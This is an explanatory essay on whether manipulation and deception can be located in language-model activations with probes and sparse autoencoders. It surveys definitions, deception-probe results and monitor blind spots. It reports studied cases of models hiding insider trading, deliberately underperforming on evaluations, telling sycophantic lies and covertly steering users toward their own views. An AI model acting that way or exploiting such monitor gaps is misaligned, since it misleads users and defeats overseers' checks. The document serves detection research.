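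Researchers can sometimes check a representation against what people do, as the study of review histories did. With the solar cell planner, they could test whether the activations that seem to represent a funder's opinion predict real funding decisions. Accurate predictions would be good evidence that the planner models the funder, but they would not show whether it had manipulated the funder, because the record of an approved budget may look the same whether the planner's report was honest or misleading.

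## Whether manipulation is one concept that a method could find

To find manipulation in a network, researchers need labelled examples of it, so they have to decide what counts. Philosophers have not settled this even for people. If the word covers several things, a method may find one of them and miss the rest, or it may find something that manipulation shares with honest persuasion.

### What philosophers mean by manipulation

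The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) opens with Irving, who has given Tonya reasons but failed to change her mind. He might now exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement, or threaten to withdraw his friendship. People could reasonably call any of these manipulation. Most attempts to define what they have in common fall into three groups.

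On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this account covers subliminal advertising as people imagine it, but none of Irving's tactics, because Tonya still thinks about what to do. A looser version defines manipulation as hidden influence. That covers misdirection, but not a teenager's nagging for a new phone, because the teenager hides neither the nagging nor its aim.

Another account, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes as the most influential, treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion, as Iago does to Othello. Philosophers disagree about whether the belief or emotion must be faulty or the manipulator only has to think it is. Nagging and emotional blackmail are difficult cases for this account too, since the victim may believe nothing false.

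The pressure account was developed to cover such cases. For example, a doctor makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to keep the relationship pleasant, without being convinced that they should. Most philosophers who describe manipulation as pressure claim this only of some manipulation, because secretly planting a false belief in someone doesn't put pressure on them.

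Robert Noggle has tried to unite trickery and pressure by treating both as ways of inducing a mistake. Someone who gives in to pressure makes the mistake of choosing against their better judgement. Others doubt that a definition exists. Felicia Ackerman lists features such as deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, and argues that none of them is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen regards manipulation as a cluster concept, whose members resemble the clear examples to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary.

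A network might still have a single representation of manipulation, just as people can recognise dogs without being able to define them. But two teams that start from different accounts of manipulation will label the same conversations differently, and their probes may then find different things.

### Definitions written for AI

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four ingredients that a definition might use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

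An AI has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can test for this by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and looking for a path from the AI's action to its reward that passes through the person. In the solar cell example, the report affects the funder's opinion, which affects the budget, which affects the cell. That path exists whether the report is honest or exaggerated, so the incentive alone doesn't show which it is.

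Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition is closer to what people mean by manipulation, but some tests for it require access to the system's world model and goals. They suggest that interpretability tools could help. A search for manipulation would then be partly circular, because researchers would need the definition to label their examples and the results of the search to apply the definition.

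Researchers can supply the aim themselves, so that they know what the chatbot was told to do. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) gave a chatbot a hidden incentive in four versions of an experiment and used two non-manipulative versions for comparison. However, an aim that a model forms by itself may look different inside the network.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) recommends it as a proxy for manipulation, since more covert influence is on average more manipulative, but warns that it sometimes fails. Harm is also an unreliable sign. Making people organ donors unless they object exploits their inertia but arguably does them no harm.

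Other definitions combine these ingredients or leave most of them out. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, includes a measure based mainly on the listener, which counts an effect as manipulation only if the user's way of understanding, sense of risk or logic for making decisions has changed. By that standard a failed attempt does not count, and a good teacher might score highly.

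The most exact definition is for deception, and Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues wrote it for causal games, which are diagrams of who knows what, who decides what, and who gains. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund apply it to a small war game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023). A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and an opponent sees this and decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

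Suppose the opponent attacks whenever the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending, so it bluffs. This is deception if the signaller intentionally causes the opponent's decision, the opponent has a false belief, and the signaller does not share that belief. Each condition has a test:

- The opponent believes that the signaller is strong, because it acts as it would if it had observed strength, and it would have attacked if it had observed weakness.
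- The signaller intends the opponent to hold back, because if that were guaranteed, a weak signaller would prefer to retreat and score 3.
- The signaller doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would defend whether it had observed strength or weakness.

All three tests concern what the players would do in other circumstances, so a researcher can apply them without examining a network's internals, at least in a game small enough to check every case. A system could therefore satisfy them without storing a representation of deception. The definition also leaves out guilt trips and nagging.

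The definitions need different facts:

| Definition | The speaker's aim | The listener's beliefs | What the listener would endorse on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Only if the aim is what has to be hidden | Yes, whether they notice the influence | No |
| Trickery | Yes, in versions where the speaker must regard the belief or emotion as faulty | Yes | Sometimes, to judge whether fear or guilt is excessive |
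| Pressure | Yes | Only how costly a refusal seems | Often, to judge what they would choose without the pressure |
| Deception in a causal game | Yes | Yes | No |
| The listener measure in *CogManip* | No | Yes, before and after | No |

### The same true sentence about a medicine

Suppose a patient is choosing between an older tablet and a newer one. A doctor truthfully tells them that about 1 in 100 people who take the older tablet get severe muscle pain. The newer tablet causes the same pain in 3 out of 100 people.

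An honest doctor gives both figures, but a corrupt doctor who earns a fee for every patient on the newer tablet gives only the first. The patient concludes that the newer tablet is gentler and chooses it. The corrupt doctor has said nothing false and has manipulated the patient only by selecting which facts to give. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) includes omission and misleading but true claims in its taxonomy of deception, as well as fabrication.

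A hurried doctor who forgets the second figure says the same words as the corrupt one and leaves the patient with the same false belief. Most people would call the hurried doctor careless rather than manipulative, because the two doctors have different aims.

The aim can matter even when nobody leaves anything out. Suppose instead that the newer tablet causes no muscle pain but works less well, and that both the honest and the corrupt doctor explain this in full to a patient who has an exaggerated dread of muscle pain. The honest doctor mentions the 1 in 100 because the patient ought to know it, and the corrupt doctor mentions it because they expect the dread to outweigh everything else. The words, the facts and the effect on the patient could all be the same, in which case a measure based only on the listener would give both doctors the same score.

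If an AI were playing the doctor, a representation that told these cases apart would have to combine what the AI expects the patient to believe or feel after hearing the sentence with what the patient would conclude given all the relevant facts and time to weigh them calmly. It would also have to encode whether the AI chose the sentence because of the gap between the two, since the hurried doctor also leaves such a gap but doesn't choose the words for that reason.

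The war game suggests a way to check why a doctor left out the second figure. If the patient were certain to take the newer tablet anyway, the corrupt doctor would gain nothing by hiding the figure, but the hurried doctor would still forget it.

A probe trained on passages that readers have marked as manipulative can learn to recognise threats and flattery. But it can distinguish the two doctors only if the activations also contain information missing from the sentence itself, about the fee, the patient and the reason for the choice. A model is more likely to represent this information when it is choosing what to say than when it is reading somebody else's transcript.

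### Four things a model might hold

A researcher could attach the label "manipulation" to at least four different things in a network.

The simplest concept a method could find is the meaning of the word "manipulation". A model can define manipulation without doing it, and the word also has uses that don't concern people, as when a scientist manipulates variables. The Jacobian lens, a 2026 method that describes an activation by the words it makes a model more likely to say, produced "manipulation" while a model was falsifying data, but the word could refer to altering the data or to misleading people.

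A model may also recognise when one person manipulates another, as a reader of *Othello* does. Content moderators would find this useful, but it is not evidence of whether the model itself manipulates people.

A model may also predict that a certain message will change a certain person's mind. Honest advice requires this too, since a doctor has to know which explanation a patient will understand. Recognising a tactic is different from predicting its effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used an AI judge, which found manipulative cues in 30.3% of a model's replies on public policy when the researchers explicitly steered the model towards such cues, and in 8.8% when they did not. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common cues, yet people who received them were less likely to change their beliefs. Maligning other groups and sowing doubt were associated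 with more belief change. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear mostly on people who were already resisting. Still, a detector of appeals to fear would poorly predict which messages change people's minds.

The fourth is the model's own plan to change someone's mind by such means. The safeguard depends on finding this one, and it is the hardest to identify. A planner could form such a plan without storing any general concept of manipulation. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence exerted without regard for whether it reveals good reasons to the person, so on his account the planner wouldn't even need to aim to mislead anyone.

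Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested experimentally for something like a plan. He distinguishes a model that merely prefers a false answer from one that prefers it because it would mislead the recipient. If the recipient's knowledge affects that preference, the model is doing more than producing false text. In guessing games and simulated stock trading, he found some deceptive-looking behaviour without the mechanism that might explain it, and other cases in which the recipient's knowledge did affect the model's preference. He adds that even this would not show that the deception originated with the model, since the objective may have come from its instructions.

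Most studies test only one or two of these four things, so the evidence on whether they share a representation is indirect.

### Probes for persuasion

*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025) trained probes on the activations of a small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, as it read conversations in which one speaker tried to persuade another. One probe predicted whether the attempt succeeded. Another classified the persuader's appeals as logical, emotional or based on credibility, and five more predicted the listener's personality traits. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, about 100 for each class.

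Researchers usually score such probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. On a different set of AI-written conversations, the success probe reached an AUC of 1 at the second-to-last turn. It also transferred to conversations between people in which one asked the other to donate to charity. It did best around the middle of these conversations, when people usually said whether they would give.

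This timing suggests that the probe mostly detects agreement the listener has already expressed, rather than predicting which message will change someone's mind. In one failed persuasion attempt, its estimate of success fell when the listener refused, then rose again when the conversation ended with "Have a nice day!"

The strategy labels were also not very reliable, since GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed on them only moderately (0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The personality probes gave mixed results.

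Jaipersaud and colleagues reasonably suggest that similar probes could help study manipulation, but their own probes don't test for it. A successful appeal for charity may be completely honest, and Llama was reading conversations that others had written, so it had no plan of its own for the probes to find. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) points to a wider problem with the label "persuasion", which covers both open argument and covert exploitation. Some tests score what a listener reports believing, while others score whether a payment was made.

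### Probes for deception

The evidence on deception is better, because researchers can often tell whether a model's statement is false and whether the model had reason to know it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe meant to detect the intention to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests its limits.

Goldowsky-Dill's team told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supplied the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe might be trained on "The blue whale is the" without the ending that makes the sentence true or false. The only difference it could learn was therefore the one made by the instruction. The probe scored an AUC above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately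 did badly on an evaluation. This is good evidence that some representation of deceptive intent generalizes from simple factual statements to more realistic deception.

The score doesn't carry over to every model. When Natarajan and colleagues used the same instructions with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the probe scored only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance and 0.374, worse than guessing, on a set of lies told under pressure. In one of the pressure scenarios, the model played a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company, and the probe flagged its truthful answer as deceptive. Earlier studies had found that such probes also flag fiction and role-play.

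Natarajan and colleagues then trained a separate probe for each of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and partial truth. Across ten datasets, the general probe averaged an AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best type of probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. In a fairer test on artificial examples whose type of deception was known, the matching probe beat the general one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three in only 8.

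The types differ less than their names do. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks, white lies and false alarms gave nearly the same scores, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.97. The 16 probes fell into four groups, one of which contained only the counterfeiting probe.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) shows that failed transfer can also be misleading, because it can lead researchers to infer separate concepts where a shared direction exists. Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 to separate true statements from false ones in five areas, including logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained in one area worked in the others, but it scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. When they trained one probe on all their data, including examples of sycophantic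 lies, it did well on everything. A shared direction therefore existed that the probes trained on one area had missed, but finding it took labelled examples of sycophantic lies.

The general direction may not be the one the model uses. Steering along directions specific to one area made the model more confident of correct answers, while steering along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not always occur together.

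The strongest evidence for a single concept comes from *Rift* (2026). *Rift* describes each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts, which allows comparison between models of different sizes. A probe trained on Qwen detected deception in two other model families. It also worked across languages and on lies prompted in a different way. If this holds for stronger models, one search could find much of the deception that a model carries out on instruction.

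Deception is harder to detect when models haven't been instructed to deceive. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors that were nearly perfect on instructed deception scored between 0.53 and 0.72 on spontaneous deception. The missed lies were subtle, so the lower scores may partly reflect how hard such lies are for anyone to spot.

Some lies cannot be identified from the transcript alone. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four models. In one part, whether a reply is a lie depends on what the model knows. An AI judge reading the transcripts could not detect these lies, and of the benchmark's three probes, only the one trained on the benchmark's own examples could. This resembles the problem of the two doctors, and it suggests that activations can contain the relevant information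 even when a general probe misses it.

A detector for knowing deceit will also miss a model that believes it is doing right. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models that behaved with equal hostility, a "liar" and a "fanatic" that sincerely believed in what it was doing. A probe at the layers where intent seemed to form flagged the liar 96% of the time, the fanatic 21% of the time, and an honest model 33% of the time. The fanatic therefore looked slightly more honest than the honest model. A solar cell planner that had come to believe its glowing reports were fair could escape detection in the same way.

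*Did you lie?* (2026) found that all four detectors it tested worked better on more capable models, which is some reason to expect detection to improve. But *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that developers effectively train some so-called deception probes to detect lies, so these probes may miss cases like the corrupt doctor, who told no lies.

### Advice that favours the model's own side

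Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to the medicine example in *Advising or Convincing?*. They first made six models choose a side on 220 questions with no correct answer, such as whether a government should cancel student debt. In separate conversations, they asked each model either to argue for a given side or to help a user who leaned one way.

Two AI judges scored each reply from −4 to 4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the model's own side. Let *a* be the score when the user leans towards the model's side and *b* the score when they lean away. The influence of the model's own view is (*a* + *b*)/2, and the influence of the user's view is (*a* − *b*)/2. A model that always agrees with the user scores 4 and −4, so the influence of its own view is 0 and that of the user's view is 4. A model that scores 3 and 1 favours its own side whichever way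 the user leans, and the two influences are 2 and 1.

When Pradhan and colleagues asked for an argument, all six models argued either side at nearly full strength. When the user wanted help thinking a question through, the models leaned towards their own side, some much more than others. They criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when they disagreed with it and 16% of the time when they agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't mention having a view of its own.

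Linear probes on three of the models could detect whether the model agreed with the user. The clearest case was Ministral. Its answers on public policy followed the user almost perfectly, but a probe still identified the model's own side with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with a baseline of 0.53. Probes trained on one subject worked on others, although the directions they found were different.

The direction also affected the replies. When Pradhan and colleagues pushed Qwen's activations away from its own side, its average score on their scale moved from 1.29 in favour of that side to 1.76 against it. An equally strong push in a random direction did not have this effect. But when the model was arguing for an assigned side, the same push had almost no effect, even though the probe could still detect the signal.

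An alarm attached to this signal would therefore go off during an honest debating exercise as well as during covert steering. The signal stands for something like "I disagree with this", and the advice is covert because of how the model uses the signal. Pradhan and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may partly track a broader direction related to the assistant's persona.

Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. It fits the hidden-influence account, since most users don't learn that the model favors one side. It fits the trickery account only if the model gives reasons that are bad or that it regards as bad. A colleague who sincerely thinks you are making a mistake may also argue against it without stating an opinion, and nobody has shown that these models aim to mislead. The experiment shows that one ingredient of manipulation can be read from a network, but not that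 the network represents manipulation itself.

### A family of concepts and several detectors

These results suggest that manipulation is more likely a family of concepts than a single one. Philosophers haven't agreed on a feature that covers both trickery and pressure. Even deception, which is only part of manipulation, splits into groups. Flattery seems to split too. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement, and could strengthen or weaken each without affecting the others.

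The case against a single concept isn't conclusive. Ying and colleagues' joint probe gives reason not to infer separate concepts just because a probe fails to transfer, and *Rift* suggests that at least instructed deception has a common core. Nobody has run an equivalent test that covers guilt trips, selective truths and threats together, so researchers could still find a shared direction for manipulation.

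Having several kinds of manipulation rather than one is less of a problem for developers who only want to be warned of it, since they could build a detector for each kind. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that an organisation decide which kinds of deception it fears most and train a probe for each. Their 16 types of deception fell into four groups, so the number of detectors might be manageable.

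Using more detectors produces more false alarms. One detector that wrongly flags 1% of a million honest plans produces 10,000 false alarms. Ten such detectors that make their mistakes independently would together flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of the honest plans, producing about 96,000 false alarms. If their mistakes overlap, the number is lower, but then the detectors are probably also catching many of the same cases of manipulation. The developers could reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold for each detector, but they would then miss more manipulation.

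A list of detectors also covers only the kinds of manipulation that somebody has thought of. If Cohen is right that the concept has no clear boundary, there is no definite point at which the list would be complete.

Researchers could also look for the ingredients of manipulation instead of the concept itself, and flag any plan that depends on a difference between what the planner expects the funder to believe and what the planner predicts is true. This one test would cover exaggeration, omission and misleading truths, if researchers could read both reliably. It would catch the corrupt doctor who hides the second figure but miss the one who gives every figure and relies on the patient's dread, because that patient believes nothing false.

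## Locating a concept with labelled examples and feature dictionaries

A team that wants to monitor several kinds of manipulation, or the elements they share, must first find each one in the model's activations. It can train a probe on labelled examples, or train a sparse autoencoder without labels and search the resulting features. Both methods often work for concrete concepts such as a topic or a language, but their weaknesses are more serious for manipulation, which is rarer and more abstract.

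### How a probe learns the wrong direction

To train a probe, researchers run a network on labelled texts and record an activation *h* for each one. A linear probe gives every activation the score

*w* · *h* + *b*,

where *w* · *h* means multiplying each number in the activation by a weight and adding up the results. Training chooses *w* and *b* so that manipulative examples tend to score above zero and honest ones below. The simplest choice of *w* is the difference of means, which is the average manipulative activation minus the average honest one. The number *b* then puts the boundary halfway between the two averages.

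Suppose activations have only two axes, intent to manipulate and hostility. The honest examples average (0, 0). The manipulative ones average (1, 2), because whoever collected them found mostly threats and insults. Both groups vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1 on each axis. The difference of means is *w* = (1, 2), and with this kind of noise any well-trained linear probe will end up with the same direction. The boundary falls at *w* · *h* = 2.5.

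A friendly manipulation at (1, 0) scores 1, so the probe does not flag it. The probe does flag a hostile but honest message at (0, 2), such as an angry and accurate complaint, which scores 4. With noise included, the probe flags about 25% of friendly manipulations and about 75% of honest complaints.

An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this fault. On new examples from the same collection, the probe is right 87% of the time, while a probe that used only the intent axis would be right 69% of the time. Developers who choose the probe with the best score will therefore choose the one that mostly detects hostility. Collecting more examples of the same kind would only help them estimate the wrong direction more precisely.

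### Matched pairs

The usual fix is to pair each manipulative message with an honest one that is equally hostile. A friendly pair might be at (1, 0) and (0, 0), and a hostile pair at (1, 2) and (0, 2). Both pairs differ by (1, 0), so their average difference is also (1, 0), which has no hostility component.

| Message | Position | Score along (1, 2), alarm above 2.5 | Score along (1, 0), alarm above 0.5 |
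|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly and honest | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Friendly and manipulative | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Hostile and honest | (0, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| Hostile and manipulative | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |

Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, write this as a formula. For each of *N* pairs, let *Fᵢ* be the activation for one version of a text and *Aᵢ* the activation for the other. The direction is the average difference,

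*d* = (1/*N*) Σ (*Fᵢ* − *Aᵢ*),

with every pair turned the same way round. In one of their tasks, the two versions differ only in whether a word is "she" or "he".

Manipulation rarely depends on one word, so a writer who turns the solar cell planner's exaggerated report into an honest one will probably also make it longer, more cautious and fuller of numbers. The direction will then include these differences too. Writers can remove only the differences they notice, and some can't be removed at all, because a threat without hostility may no longer be a threat.

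The case of the two doctors who leave out the same figure is harder still, because their words are identical. Researchers would have to vary the background instead, for example by stating in one version that the doctor earns a fee. The resulting direction might represent payment rather than manipulation. Probes for deception have a similar weakness when the training examples differ only in whether they include an instruction to deceive.

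The direction also depends on what is subtracted from the manipulation examples. Subtracting ordinary text gives a direction that will contain a good deal of persuasion. A team that wants to tell the exaggerated report from the honest one needs to subtract honest persuasion instead, and that comparison is much harder to label.

Drechsel and Herbold also point out that the activation just before "she" or "he" is the same for both versions, because the preceding text is the same. Researchers have to insert the word and record the activation afterwards, so the direction reflects what the network has just processed. An intervention has to act earlier, before the network predicts the word. They therefore used gradients, which measure how a small change in each number of the earlier activation would affect the network's error in predicting a given word.

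They compared six such methods on 15 tasks and ten language models. Averages of activations were best at detecting a concept, and averages of gradients were best at changing what the model did. The tasks covered concepts such as gender, religion, language and positive or negative emotion, and none required the model to represent anyone's intentions. If the result also holds for concepts that involve intentions, such as manipulation, developers may need one direction to detect a concept and a different one to remove it.

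### New combinations of concepts

Even perfect labels don't guarantee that one direction will be enough. In the earlier superposition example, a network stored physics, money and persuasion in two dimensions, as directions 120 degrees apart. A plan that combines persuasion at strength 1 with money at strength 2 has the activation (−1.5, 0.87). Replacing money with physics at the same strength changes the activation to (1.5, −0.87), the exact opposite.

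If a linear probe adds some amount to *b* for the first plan, it must subtract the same amount for the second. An empty activation, in which nothing is active, scores exactly *b*. So no linear probe can flag both plans without also flagging the empty activation. A probe trained only on examples that combine persuasion with money could classify those perfectly and still miss persuasion combined with physics.

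If at most two features are active, each with a positive strength, only one combination fits each activation. A decoder that uses this constraint can still recover the combination, but only with a non-linear calculation.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies this failure by training on some combinations of concepts and testing on others. It shows that a linear probe can be perfectly accurate on familiar combinations and fail on new ones.

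How often it happens depends on how crowded the activations are. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. A network represents features linearly if each activation is a sum of feature directions, multiplied by the features' strengths. The features are linearly accessible if linear probes can also read those strengths back. Suppose the network stores feature *j* along direction *aⱼ* with strength *zⱼ*, and researchers read feature *i* with a probe *bᵢ*. The reading is

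*ẑᵢ* = Σⱼ *zⱼ* (*bᵢ* · *aⱼ*).

Ideally *bᵢ* · *aᵢ* is 1 and every other product is 0. When there are more features than dimensions, some of the other products can't be 0, and each active feature adds interference to the reading. If *k* features are active at once and the total error has to stay below *ε*, keeping each of these other products below *ε*/*k* is enough. Random directions in *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*d*, so the number of dimensions the network needs grows roughly with *k*².

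Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement can do much better. For *m* features, with *k* active at a time, linear reading needs at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) dimensions, while the best non-linear methods need only about *k* log(*m*/*k*). Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that a network with a million concepts, 100 of them active at a time, would need about 920 dimensions for non-linear reading and about 20,000 for linear reading, compared with the 4,096 dimensions of a typical language model.

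These figures are rough because they leave out constant factors. The limit also applies to reading all million concepts accurately, so a network could still represent a few important ones with clean directions of their own. This may be why probes succeed as often as they do. Manipulation would have to be one of those concepts, which is unlikely if it seldom comes up in training.

Garg and colleagues also show that the best probe direction for a feature may differ from the direction in which the network stores it. Suppose a network stores intent along (1, 0) and hostility along (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) reads intent without interference from hostility, because its dot product with the hostility direction is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Deleting (1, −0.75) from the activations would change them differently from deleting (1, 0), even though either direction could reasonably be labelled "intent".

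### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover all the features at once, without labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out a common version. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *z*, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

*z* = *σ*(*xW*_enc + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *zW*_dec + *b*_dec.

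The function *σ* sets every strength below a threshold to zero, so most entries are inactive. Each row of the decoder matrix *W*_dec is one feature's direction in the dictionary. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₀.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and ‖*z*‖₀ is the number of active entries, so *λ* is the penalty for each active entry. In their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers instead penalised the total strength of the active entries. Under either penalty, the autoencoder scores better if it reconstructs each activation from a few features.

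After training, people or language models label each feature in the dictionary by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. A safety team can then search the labels for manipulation. However, the training loss doesn't measure meaning, so the features that reduce it may not be the ones the team wants.

### Split, absorbed and missing features

Suppose a network represents a threatening message as *m* + *t*, where *m* is a general direction for manipulation and *t* is one for threats. A dictionary with separate entries for *m* and *t* has to activate both, for a penalty of 2*λ*, while one with a single entry along *m* + *t* reconstructs the activation just as well for a penalty of *λ*. Training therefore favours the combined entry, and the general manipulation entry doesn't activate on threatening messages, an effect researchers call absorption.

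Absorption is hard to notice. The texts that activate the manipulation entry are all manipulative, and reading them doesn't reveal the manipulative texts that fail to activate it. An engineer has to test the entry on labelled threats to discover that it misses them.

The dictionary may also have no general entry for manipulation. A larger dictionary can divide a broad concept into narrower features, such as flattery in business letters, guilt between relatives and false deadlines in advertisements, which is called feature splitting. A monitor can combine these features if somebody finds them all, but how many there are and what each one covers depend on the size of the dictionary as well as on the network.

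Rare concepts are at a further disadvantage because adding an entry for one lowers the average loss by less. Suppose that leaving out a feature adds 4 to the squared error each time the feature occurs, and that *λ* is 1. Adding an entry for the feature then lowers the loss by 3 per occurrence. That averages 0.003 per word if the feature occurs once in 1,000 words, but 0.00003 if it occurs once in 100,000. A dictionary of limited size will therefore favor the more common feature. Developers could train the autoencoder on text with far more manipulation in it, but they would need a way to find that text.

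Dictionary training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same network can produce different dictionaries. Drechsel and Herbold list this among the obstacles to finding a chosen concept in an autoencoder, and Jørgensen and Hansen warn that the features may not be a complete list. A team that finds no manipulation feature in one dictionary has therefore learned little about the network. Finding similar features in several independent runs would be better evidence that the network itself contains something like them.

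Barin-Pacela and colleagues traced much of autoencoders' failure on new combinations of concepts to the dictionary. They made artificial data in which they knew the true direction of every concept. To test whether the encoder was at fault, since it has to estimate the active features in a single step, they replaced it with a slower algorithm that solves a separate problem for each activation. Failures persisted with the autoencoder's own dictionary, but with the true dictionary the same algorithm recovered new combinations almost perfectly at every size they tested.

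So the learned directions were substantially wrong, and better decoding could not make up for it. An older method of learning dictionaries did better on small problems but also failed when there were many concepts. Nobody has the true dictionary for a language model, so this experiment can't be repeated on one. But on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the slower algorithm with a learned dictionary beat a standard type of autoencoder on all eight datasets tested, so some of the weakness probably comes from current autoencoders and not from feature dictionaries in general.

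The last gap is whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. When researchers change a feature, they usually first calculate the leftover,

*e* = *x* − *x̂*,

then edit the feature, decode the result and add *e* back, so that the rest of the activation stays intact. Suppose the network represents manipulation at strength 3 and the dictionary entry captures only 2 of it. Setting the entry to zero removes 2, and the remaining 1 returns with *e*. The features would show no manipulation while a third of it continued through the network.

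### Using labels to choose features

Autoencoders have been disappointing for steering. AxBench, a benchmark that tests methods for making a model bring a given concept into its answers, reported that even simple baselines beat autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen thought the labels might be at fault. Earlier work had mostly asked language models to describe what each feature meant, so Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, which users tag with topics such as "baseball".

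They treated each feature as a probe that predicted the tag if it was active on a large enough share of the words in a post. They then measured how well these predictions matched the tags that users had chosen. They dropped rare tags and features that barely affected the output, and kept the 50 best matches. Then they fixed each chosen feature at a high value in Gemma 2 while the model answered unrelated requests. GPT-4o rated the answers for fluency, for following the request and for including the topic.

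With features chosen this way, the autoencoders performed almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but telling the model to include the topic still worked better. Some of the improvement may come from choosing a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas the earlier study used one strength for all of them.

This supports using autoencoders, but it requires the labels they were meant to make unnecessary. No forum has thousands of posts that users have reliably tagged as manipulative. Adding a topic is also easier than removing one, because a single strong baseball feature is enough to make a model write about baseball.

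Drechsel and Herbold prefer to learn one feature for the chosen concept instead of a whole dictionary. That is probably the better first step for manipulation, as Nanda's team also found for concepts that researchers can name in advance. An autoencoder is more useful as a second step, because it may reveal confounds that nobody thought to match. For instance, if the features most active on the manipulative examples concern insults, the probe is likely to have the hostility problem.

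### Features for a whole turn

An ordinary autoencoder processes one position in the text at a time, while manipulation can extend over a paragraph or a conversation. For example, a selective report may be manipulative without containing any manipulative words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an early experiment with a remedy, the turn-averaged autoencoder. The researchers average the activations over each speaker's turn and train the autoencoder on the averages.

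This leaves far fewer feature activations to interpret. If 50 features are active at each position, an ordinary autoencoder produces 25,000 activations for a 500-token reply, while the turn-averaged version produces only 50. The turn-averaged features also tend to be more abstract. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, and the assistant wrongly answered 95. The most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active turn-averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

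The researchers trained both kinds on the same layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare them. Given the features of one turn, Claude could pick out that turn from ten random turns 95% of the time with the ordinary features and 74% with the averaged ones. The ordinary features did better because they often reveal particular words. But Claude preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time.

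Averaging works better for manipulation that runs through a whole reply, such as steady flattery or one-sided selection of facts, than for a brief remark. If a manipulative sentence takes up 20 of 500 tokens and activates a direction at strength 10 throughout, and the direction is inactive elsewhere, the average is only 0.4. Averages also discard order, so a reply that frightens the reader and then offers a way out looks much like one that mentions the same things in reverse. Detecting a tactic that takes several turns would require averaging over the conversation or comparing each turn with the next. Anthropic's experiment covered only single turns.

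### The late-2026 case for single neurons

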